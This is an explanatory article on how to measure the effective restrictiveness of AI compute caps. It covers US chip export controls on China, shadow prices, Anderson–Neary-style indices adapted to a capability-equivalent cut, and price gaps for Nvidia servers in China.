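# How to measure how much a compute cap restricts AI capability

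## What compute caps are and when a cap binds

A compute cap is an enforceable limit on how much computing power, or compute, an AI developer, a company or a country may own, buy, rent or use. Compute is one of the main inputs to modern AI, along with data and algorithms. It is the easiest of the three to regulate because it depends on specialised chips that only a handful of firms can make. The largest real case of a compute cap is the United States' restrictions on sales of such chips to China, which began in October 2022. Researchers have also proposed worldwide caps, under which nobody could train an AI model above a certain size.

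A compute cap sets a numerical limit, such as a number of chips or calculations, but it is hard to tell from the number alone how much the cap restricts AI capability. A limit of 750 chips doesn't restrict a company that needs 500. A company that needs 5,000 may lose most of what it planned to build, or it may get by with other hardware, more efficient software or chips rented abroad. A cap's nominal stringency is how tight it is on paper, while its effective restrictiveness is how much capability it removes after accounting for price changes, substitutes and leaks.

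### Units of compute

"Compute" can mean an amount of calculation or the machinery that performs it, and caps exist on both. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. FLOP/s is the rate at which they carry them out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. A simple product links the two:

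total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of work

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days.

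US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. For the H100 that gives 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the product stays the same. Analysts also express whole clusters in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts one H100e at 15,824 TPP, so dividing a cluster's total TPP by 15,824 gives its size in H100e. Both units measure only peak arithmetic speed, not how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so two chips with equal TPP can perform quite differently on the same job.

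Developers use compute at two stages. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal parameters over huge amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run a copy of it. Each answer takes little compute, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use far more than training did. Reasoning models also get better results by calculating for longer before they answer, so inference compute can increase capability too.

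More training compute usually gives a more capable model. According to scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developer increases model size, data and compute together. Performance on real tasks improves less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps. Either way, there is no fixed conversion from FLOP to capability, and halving a developer's compute does not halve what its models can do.

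### Four kinds of cap

Some caps limit the operations in a single training run. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. The ban would reach well below the frontier. By their figures, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists that proposal's threshold as 10^25 FLOP. Across the eight proposals for international agreements that it compares, the thresholds run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of the proposals also limit FLOP/s.

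A cap set at a given number of FLOP is tighter if the regulator counts more kinds of compute toward it. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final main run. Under the EU's AI Act, the total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

A cap on hardware ownership limits the rate of calculation rather than the total amount, since someone with fewer chips can run them for longer. The draft treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need around five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the ownership limit reinforces the training limit.

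The US government came close to imposing an ownership cap on most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out the cap in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule left eighteen allies largely free to buy chips, kept the strict rules for China and other embargoed countries, and gave every other country a fixed allocation of TPP for 2025 to 2027. These allocations were looser than they looked because data-centre companies that passed a security review would get their own, which would not count against their host country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

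Caps on chips sold to a country are the oldest kind in force, and they limit either the performance of each chip or the number of chips sold. Most US limits are on performance. The seller needs a licence for chips above a certain TPP, but a buyer may order any number of chips below it. Limits on quantity are rarer. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip includes one, which caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold to US customers, so the cap rises with US sales.

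The newest kind of cap limits the computing power a company can rent. The customer never owns or imports a chip, so the rule has to work through the data centre and its suppliers. The US rule of November 2026 is the first large example.

Reporting thresholds are often stated in the same units as caps, but they don't forbid training above them. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A developer that accepts these duties may train with ten or a hundred times that much compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using such thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny. A reporting threshold affects capability only through the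 cost and delay of compliance, so a count of compute limits around the world should exclude it.

### Binding, slack and shadow price

A cap binds if the capped party would use more compute without it. Otherwise it is slack. Suppose a government allows each AI lab 750 chips, and one lab wants 500 at the going price. The cap is slack for that lab, and the government could lower it to 600 without changing what the lab does. The cap binds for a second lab that wants 5,000 chips, leaving it 4,250 short.

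The shortfall counts chips, and chips differ in value. The first few hundred may go to the lab's best project and the last few hundred to something marginal. Economists therefore look at the shadow price, which is what one more unit of compute would be worth to the capped party. Let chips cost $30,000 each, and let the value of an additional chip to the second lab fall in a straight line, from $80,000 for the first to $30,000 for the 5,000th:

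value of one more chip = $80,000 − $10 × (chips already in use)

Without a cap, the lab buys chips until the next one is worth no more than it costs, which happens at 5,000 chips. With the cap, it stops at 750, where one more chip would be worth $72,500. This shadow price exceeds the market price by $42,500, so the lab would pay up to that much extra for one chip beyond the cap. The lost surplus on the 4,250 chips it doesn't buy is about $90 million (half of 4,250 × $42,500). For the lab that wants 500 chips, the shadow price equals the market price. Some textbooks subtract the market price first and call the difference the shadow price of the cap, so a cap that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero.

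Real demand for compute may not follow a straight line. If the second lab has one project, and that project needs all 5,000 chips at once, the cap prevents the project, but the shadow price is low because a 751st chip would be worth almost nothing. More often, the lab can use fewer chips for longer. All else equal, a run that takes 30 days on 5,000 chips takes 200 days on 750. The run then finishes almost six months later, and how much that matters depends on how fast the lab's rivals move.

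A fixed cap that doesn't bind now can also start to bind as demand grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that the training compute of notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Part of that growth came from faster chips and longer runs, so the number of chips rose more slowly. But even if the small lab's needs only double each year, it will want more than 750 chips in about seven months.

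### The US controls on chips for China

The controls have loosened as well as tightened, so anyone measuring their effect has to specify which version they mean. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries, with effect from 17 November 2023. The main threshold became 4,800 TPP per chip, less than a third of an H100's TPP. Chips with at least 1,600 TPP were also controlled if their performance per unit of chip area was high enough. The revision also required a licence for deliveries anywhere in the world to firms headquartered in China.

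The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. In May 2025, around the time companies would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule's country allocations never limited anyone's purchases.

The US government tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. In July it promised to grant the licences. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a government share of the revenue.

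The formal version appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. For chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review. Exporters have to certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American customers' orders. The change applied only to buyers located in China or Macau, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese firm might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but could expect a refusal for the same chips in Singapore. Some exporters wondered whether the rule on subsidiaries still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

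Chinese companies could not freely buy advanced chips for their foreign offices, but they could still rent such chips in other companies' data centres, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are China, Macau and the other places under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the advanced chips involved. The National Law Review (2026) lists the other main terms:

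- The rule applies to chips already in place. A data centre that starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold needs authorisation, and one that already did so has 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports.
- Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt.
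- BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

A cap of 12,000,000 TPP permits 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, which agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is compatible with the same cap if each chip has about 36,000 TPP. Because the cap on total capacity is fixed, it will permit fewer chips as chips improve.

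The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, a customer at the threshold could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, or in half that time with 8-bit arithmetic. This is a small amount of compute by the standards of leading labs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

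Whether 758 chips is really the limit depends first on licensing, because a licence threshold works as a cap only if the government refuses licences. If a Chinese lab wants 5,000 chips' worth of capacity, BIS approval would leave it facing only paperwork and delay, while a refusal would keep it at 758. BIS reviews applications for remote access case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS will be open to issuing licences, though the criteria remain unstated. Most direct sales to restricted countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two rules with the same threshold could therefore have very different effects, depending on how much capacity BIS licenses above it.

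How chips are counted also matters. According to Katten, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" centres that share resources or workloads. A company that rented 750 chips at each of seven unconnected sites would apparently stay under the threshold at each one while having more than 5,000 chips in total. It could hardly use them all for one large training run, because spreading the run across the sites would link them, but separate smaller jobs look feasible.

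Other features could make the rule stricter in practice than its numerical limit. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing of a prohibited use. A cautious operator may refuse all Chinese customers to avoid that risk, even one that wants only 100 chips. However, WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted it, has not become law.

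### Prices, substitution and leakage

Even a clear limit with no licences would not settle a cap's effective restrictiveness, because a binding cap changes behaviour. The first change is in prices. Buyers inside the cap bid for the remaining compute, so its price rises toward the shadow price, and whoever can still supply it earns the difference. Outside the cap, the same chips can become cheaper because demand has fallen. The higher price inside directs compute to the most valuable projects, which reduces the loss of capability. It also makes the other two responses more profitable.

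One of these is substitution. The lab that wanted 5,000 chips can buy weaker ones that fall below the limit, buy from domestic makers, or hire researchers to get more out of the chips it has. Barnett points out that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit on training FLOP would have to fall over time to keep the same models out of reach. How much substitution helps depends on how easily, and at what cost, the lab can replace one input with another.

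The other is leakage, which is compute that arrives through channels the cap was meant to close or does not cover. Examples include smuggling, the purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries that BIS described when it issued the Diffusion Rule, and the rented data centres of Southeast Asia, although renting was widely understood to be legal. If the lab limited to 750 chips rents another 2,000 abroad, it has 2,750, and an estimate based on 750 would overstate its shortfall by almost 90%.

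## Choosing what the measure should report

Two analysts who agree on the chip count can still disagree about how restrictive a cap is, because they may be measuring different effects. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, found that limits on chipmaking equipment had badly slowed China's chip industry, and that a shortage of chips had kept Chinese firms out of the market for data centres abroad. It added that Chinese companies may also have struggled to serve their models to large numbers of users. But it found that the controls had "not really" made Chinese models worse, so someone could quote the article as evidence either that the controls work or that they have failed.

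In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas argues that export controls have no well-defined measure of success. As a result, Harithas says, analysts count whatever is easy to count and alternate between praising the controls and condemning them.

### Five yardsticks

There are at least five reasonable things to report, and each suits a different decision.

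| Yardstick | Unit | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap | Dollars or per cent above the outside price | How much to spend on enforcement, since the gap is what a smuggler can earn |
| Missing compute | Chips, FLOP/s or FLOP | How many licences to grant, and whether domestic chips could fill the shortage |
| Missing capability | Points on a capability index, or tasks a model can no longer do | Whether a rival's models pose a particular threat |
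| Delay | Months until a given milestone | Whether there is time to prepare defences or do safety research |
| Added cost of a fixed capability | Dollars or per cent | Who can still afford to build a given model |

The lab that wants 5,000 chips is allowed only 750. Before any substitution or leakage, it lacks 85% of the compute it wants, the price gap is 142% (a shadow price of $72,500 against a market price of $30,000), and its 30-day training run finishes 170 days late. If the lab's only project needed all 5,000 chips at once, the missing compute would still be 85%, but the price gap would vanish. A regulator who looked only at prices would then conclude that the cap did not restrict the lab, even though it had stopped the lab's only project.

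Missing compute is the most common measure in the debate over China, probably because chips are easier to count than anything else in the table. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under very generous assumptions about its factories. That estimate helps an official judge whether Chinese chips could replace American ones. It is much less useful for judging Chinese AI, partly because a country may not use all the chips it owns. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle.

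Missing capability and added cost can both be read from the same curve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) plots a model's performance against the cost of training it. When chips and algorithms improve, the curve shifts, so a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model and a developer who wants a fixed level of performance pays less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A binding cap shifts the curve the other way, so a developer may get a worse model, pay more, or some of both.

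The two readings can differ a lot. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues note, so a cap that doubled the cost of training one would barely affect its accuracy. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief calls the chip controls effective, even with current levels of smuggling, because they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development. Even if that is right, a developer with enough money could pay the extra cost and lose no capability.

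Both readings are also hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a common scale, measures algorithmic progress both ways. The median estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about tenfold a year, but individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by a median of 0.4 units a year on the paper's scale, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6.

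A delay in months is the easiest result to explain to a minister, but it depends on the milestone. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the time horizon, the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. They compared a scenario in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate with one in which it slows in line with the company's own projections. The slowdown delayed agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay was seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown.

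These forecasts assume that compute limits the pace of algorithmic research. If AI systems could speed up that research without more compute, the delays would be shorter. Analysts can also convert a capability gap into months by dividing it by the pace of progress, but they have to choose a pace. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-point gap is therefore six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

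### How economists measure trade restrictions

Economists have long had a similar problem with trade policy, since a country may have thousands of tariffs (taxes on imports) as well as quotas that limit quantities. Simply scoring the rules has worked poorly. In 1997 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created a ten-point index, which *The IMF's Trade Restrictiveness Index* (Krishna, 2009) reviewed for the IMF's evaluation office. The index sorted countries into five bands by average tariff and three bands by the share of their trade subject to quotas and similar barriers. A country with such barriers on 2% of its trade got the same rating for them as a country with barriers on 24%. Nigeria complained that the index made its trade policy look too restrictive compared with South Africa's, and in 2005 the IMF told its staff to stop using the index in their reports.

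Krishna's main objection is that the index was not based on a model, so nobody could say what a score of 6 measured. A system that assigned points to each feature of a compute cap, such as a FLOP threshold or a rental limit, would have the same defect.

James Anderson and Peter Neary's trade restrictiveness index measures trade barriers by the harm they do to a country's welfare. It is the uniform tariff that would do the same harm as the country's actual mix of tariffs and quotas. An index of 20% means the country would be just as well off if it replaced all its barriers with a 20% tariff on all imports. *Measuring the Restrictiveness of Trade Policy* (Anderson and Neary, 1994) introduces the index for a general audience.

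The full version needs a model of the whole economy. Krishna sets out a simpler one, due to Robert Feenstra, which treats each good separately and takes world prices as fixed. Suppose imports fall in a straight line as the price rises. A surcharge then removes a quantity of imports equal to the slope of demand times the surcharge. Buyers valued those units at more than the world price, by half the surcharge on average, so:

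welfare loss = ½ × slope × surcharge²

The index is the single surcharge that gives the same total loss when it applies to every good. If each good has a world price of 1, this works out as:

index = √(sum of slope × surcharge² ÷ sum of slopes)

In this example, two goods each have a free-trade price of 1 and free-trade imports of 2.5 units. Demand for the first good is more responsive to price, with a slope of 4 compared with 1 for the second. In case A the government puts a surcharge of 0.5 on the first good and 0.1 on the second. In case B it swaps the two surcharges.

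| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining imports of the first good | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Remaining imports of the second good | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Welfare loss | 0.505 | 0.145 |
| Import-weighted average surcharge | 17% | 30% |
| Anderson and Neary's index | 45% | 24% |

The import-weighted average surcharge is much higher in case B, but the welfare loss is more than three times as large in case A. The average misleads because it weights each surcharge by the imports that remain. In case A, the high surcharge has driven away four-fifths of the imports of the first good, so it gets little weight. A surcharge that stopped imports of a good altogether would get none. An unweighted average also fails, because it is 30% in both cases. Averaging price increases over the chips that Chinese firms still buy would have the same problem as the import-weighted average, because it would leave out the chips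 that the cap had shut out completely.

Quotas have no tariff rate, so the method replaces each one with the price gap it creates. In case A, a quota of 0.5 units on the first good would raise its price to 1.5, just as the surcharge did. But a tariff brings in revenue for the government, while the extra profit from a quota goes to whoever has the right to sell the scarce units. That profit, called the quota rent, is 0.25 (0.5 units at 0.5 each). If foreign sellers keep it, the country's loss rises from 0.505 to 0.755, and the index from 45% to 55%. Anderson and Neary's measure allows for different splits of the rent. A compute cap is also a quota, and much of its rent may go to smugglers or foreign cloud companies, which would leave the capped developers with less money for everything else.

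A country's trading partners usually care less about its welfare than about how much it buys from them. For this purpose Anderson and Neary later devised the mercantilist trade restrictiveness index, which their book *Measuring the Restrictiveness of International Trade Policy* (2005) also covers. It is the uniform tariff that would reduce the volume of imports as much as the actual barriers do. In the simple version, the formula no longer squares the surcharges:

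volume index = sum of slope × surcharge ÷ sum of slopes

This gives 42% in case A and 18% in case B. Both figures are lower than on the welfare index because welfare losses grow with the square of a surcharge, which gives the highest surcharges more weight. Krishna concludes that no single measure fits every purpose and that an analyst should first decide what to hold constant.

### The capability-equivalent cut

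For a compute cap, the natural thing to hold constant is AI capability. Let K(θ) be the capability that a developer would reach if it kept a share θ (theta) of the compute it would have had without the cap, and nothing else changed. It may plan smaller training runs to suit, but its software, staff and other resources stay as they would have been. K(1) is then its capability with no cap at all, and K(0.5) its capability with half the compute. The next step is to find the share at which

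K(θ) = capability under the real cap

The capability-equivalent cut, 1 − θ, is the plain percentage cut in compute that would reduce capability as much as the real cap does after smuggling, renting, substitution and all other effects.

Suppose that each halving of compute lowers the 5,000-chip lab's score on some capability index by 5 points, and that the lab would score 150 without a cap. If it used only the 750 chips the cap allows, or 15% of what it wanted, it would score about 136. Instead, it rents some chips abroad, buys some weaker ones and improves its software, and it scores 145. It loses 5 points, the same as from one halving of compute, so θ is 0.5. The cap is nominally an 85% cut, but the capability-equivalent cut is 50%.

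This measure is useful because it puts very different rules on one scale. A ban on the best chips, a limit on rented capacity and a slow licensing office can each have a capability-equivalent cut, although they have no common unit in law. This cut can exceed the nominal one, for instance if the remaining chips are badly suited to the lab's work. The shortage could even lead the lab to find methods it would otherwise have missed and end up above 150. No value of θ between 0 and 1 fits that case, so an analyst should report a gain.

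The capability-equivalent cut adapts Anderson and Neary's idea, and no published index appears to apply that idea to compute caps. The most similar published measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues use to value improvements to a finished model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They look for cases where a small model with the improvement beats a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times as much compute to train, the improvement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute. The capability-equivalent cut applies the same reasoning to a loss.

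Compute-equivalent gains depend on scale, and multiplying gains measured separately can overstate their combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so an estimate of the cut for a small lab may not hold for a large one. The paper also tested several improvements together, including the move to the transformer, and found a total gain of 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Someone who measures each response to a cap separately and multiplies the results could likewise overstate how much of the loss the responses recover.

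The estimated cut is also sensitive to small errors in measuring capability. If the score of 145 could be off by two points either way, the lab's cut could be anything from 34% to 62%. The flatter the curve K, the wider this range. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. If so, a large cut in compute may barely reduce capability, and a measured loss near zero would be compatible with almost any cut.

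However, whether K is flat depends partly on what it measures. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but hardly in algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude, time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, which means that halving compute shortened it by about the same percentage at any scale, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Reporting the lost capability alongside the cut is therefore safer. It also helps with comparisons between countries, because a 50% cut may reduce capability by different amounts in two countries. Krishna notes a similar weakness in Anderson and Neary's original index.

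### Which capability?

A single value of K hides whether a model has improved at one thing but not at another. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using how well a model predicts text as a common measure of progress. Pretraining loss and perplexity measure this skill, which a model learns in the first stage of training, and lower values are better. Mint's *Explained* (2026) lists some drawbacks that Pachocki acknowledged: labs test on different data, the measure doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses the large gains from letting a model reason step by step.

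Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Kaplan's figures put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at a loss of 0.876 and its o3 at 0.902, so GPT-4.5 predicts text better. But o3 scores higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

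If a cap had left a developer with GPT-4.5 instead of o3, the developer's model would have been no worse by loss but 12 points worse on the index. Other models show a similar difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. For a cap on China, an index based on many tests seems the better choice. If the worry is one specific danger, such as cyberattacks, K should measure how capable models are in that area.

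The measure should also treat training and inference compute separately. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that rules based only on training compute can understate a model's real-world impact. Training compute alone can also overstate that impact, because a cap may leave a country's best model intact while limiting how many people can use it. Suppose the 5,000-chip lab had planned to use 1,000 chips for training and 4,000 to serve customers, and leakage leaves it with 2,750. If it still uses 1,000 for training, its best model will be as good as planned, but it will have only 1,750 chips to serve customers, 56% fewer than planned.

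Something like this may have happened to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. AI Frontiers reports that the company restricted access to its models after releasing R1 in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. The simplest solution is to calculate two cuts, one for the quality of the best model and one for the amount of work a developer's models can do.

### Whose capability, and over what period?

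CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips. The paper argues that these national totals are not decisive, because China only needs to gather enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. The largest US training cluster at the time had around 100,000 chips, which China could match. The capability-equivalent cut from a cap could therefore be near zero for China's best-supplied lab and very large for the companies that gave up their chips to it.

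A country may also be able to use models it can't build. Pilz and colleagues point out that when a leading developer publishes a model's parameters, others get its capabilities without paying for the training. A cap that weakened every lab in a country might therefore have little effect on the models available there. Worldwide, the effects on different countries can offset each other, because chips that Chinese firms can't buy may go to American firms. A worldwide cap on training could instead greatly reduce capability everywhere but barely change who is ahead. Governments that care mainly about their lead over a rival should therefore estimate the loss of capability for both sides.

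The period matters because a cap's effects build up at different speeds. θ changes from year to year as stockpiles run out, smugglers find new routes and domestic factories expand. The effect on research builds more slowly. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. A lab left with a quarter of its research compute would therefore advance half as fast from the same starting point and fall further behind for as long as the cap lasted.

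Progress in that model also speeds up sharply. Capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about 3 months to cover the second. Three months of progress covers a tenth of the scale on average during the first 15 months, but an actor running three months late would be half the scale behind at month 18.

Some evidence suggests that caps slow research less than this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 advances in training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. But the estimates mostly leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Excluding advances that needed almost no compute, the number of operations used to develop an advance has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, so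 a cap that would have spared most past research could restrict much more of it by 2028.

Forecasts of the long-run effect also depend on how much compute the best models will need. CSIS expected that China could keep up for a while with smuggled, weaker and domestic chips, but not by 2030, when training a single leading model might take millions of chips. More recent figures make that less certain. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. About 33,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 FLOP in ninety days.

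## Reading a cap's tightness from prices

Prices are often the earliest evidence that a cap restricts anyone. A reporter can ask a dealer in Shenzhen what an Nvidia server costs today, but nobody publishes an up-to-date count of smuggled chips, and nobody can test the models that Chinese labs would have built without the cap. If the same server costs much more where the cap applies than elsewhere, buyers there probably want more compute than they can get. It takes more work to find out how much more they want and how much of the price difference the cap causes.

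### The price-gap method

Economists developed the procedure for import quotas. They compare the price of a good in the restricted market with the price of the same good elsewhere and express the difference as a tariff equivalent:

tariff equivalent = (price inside ÷ comparable price outside) − 1

In *Quantifying the Trade and Economic Effects of Non-Tariff Measures*, a survey for the OECD, Ferrantino (2006) calls this the "handicraft" method because the analyst works through one product at a time with simple arithmetic. Statistical models can cover many countries and products at once, but their results for any single product are less credible.

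The analyst begins by comparing prices for the same server configuration, since two servers with the same eight chips may differ in memory, networking and warranty. An average price per imported chip is unsuitable because quotas change what people import. *Estimating Tariff Equivalents of Nontariff Barriers* (Linkins and Arce, 1994) notes that limits on quantity tend to push trade towards higher-quality goods. Smuggling probably has the same effect, since a cheap server is about as hard to hide as an expensive one. The average price could then rise even if no model had become more expensive.

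The prices themselves should come from completed sales, since advertised prices are less reliable. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, the New York Post could not verify the server listings it found on Chinese social media, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers. A quoted price also means little if the seller has nothing in stock.

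The analyst then removes costs that would exist without the cap. Ferrantino lists what raises a good's price between the factory and the shop: transport to the port, international freight and insurance, tariffs, domestic taxes, and wholesalers' and retailers' margins. Suppose a server costs $1 million in the US and $3 million in China. If freight adds 2%, tax 13% and an ordinary dealer's margin 10%, the server would cost about $1.27 million in China without the cap. The adjustment lowers the tariff equivalent from 200% to 137%.

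The remainder is the mark-up from scarcity, provided that the cap binds. Quotas can bind before they are full, although in principle a partly unused quota has no effect on the price. Linkins and Arce describe the textile quotas that the US negotiated with exporting countries. In 1991 South Korea used at least 80% of its allowance in 85 of 141 product categories, but did not use all of it in any category. Exporters who couldn't tell how much allowance remained may have held back, so economists often treated a quota as binding once 80% or 90% of it was used.

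Hong Kong let its exporters trade their quota rights, which gave economists a more direct measure of how tight the quotas were. If a shirt entered the US at $10 and the right to export it cost $2, the shirt was worth $8 and the quota worked like a 25% export tax. An auction of chip export licences would reveal the value of a compute cap in the same way. Without an auction, analysts have to infer that value from hardware prices.

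*Measurement of Non-Tariff Barriers* (Deardorff and Stern, 1997), the standard guide to these methods, gives two cautions that also apply to chips. First, a tariff that matches a barrier's effect on one indicator, such as price, will not match its effect on others, such as the quantity traded. Second, there is no substitute for expertise in the particular barrier.

### What Nvidia servers cost in China

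The best-documented price is for a server with eight B300s, the top chips in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The US bans their export to China, but Chinese law doesn't forbid their sale, so traders deal in them fairly openly. In April 2026 Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters that the Chinese price had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million, and the US price from about $500,000 to $550,000. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* relays the Financial Times's finding that the Chinese price was more than 8 million yuan in June, against about $400,000 in the US. By early December the Chinese price was about 22 million yuan, according to three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post (SCMP), whose report Freedom Bunker summarises. The SCMP found US listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million.

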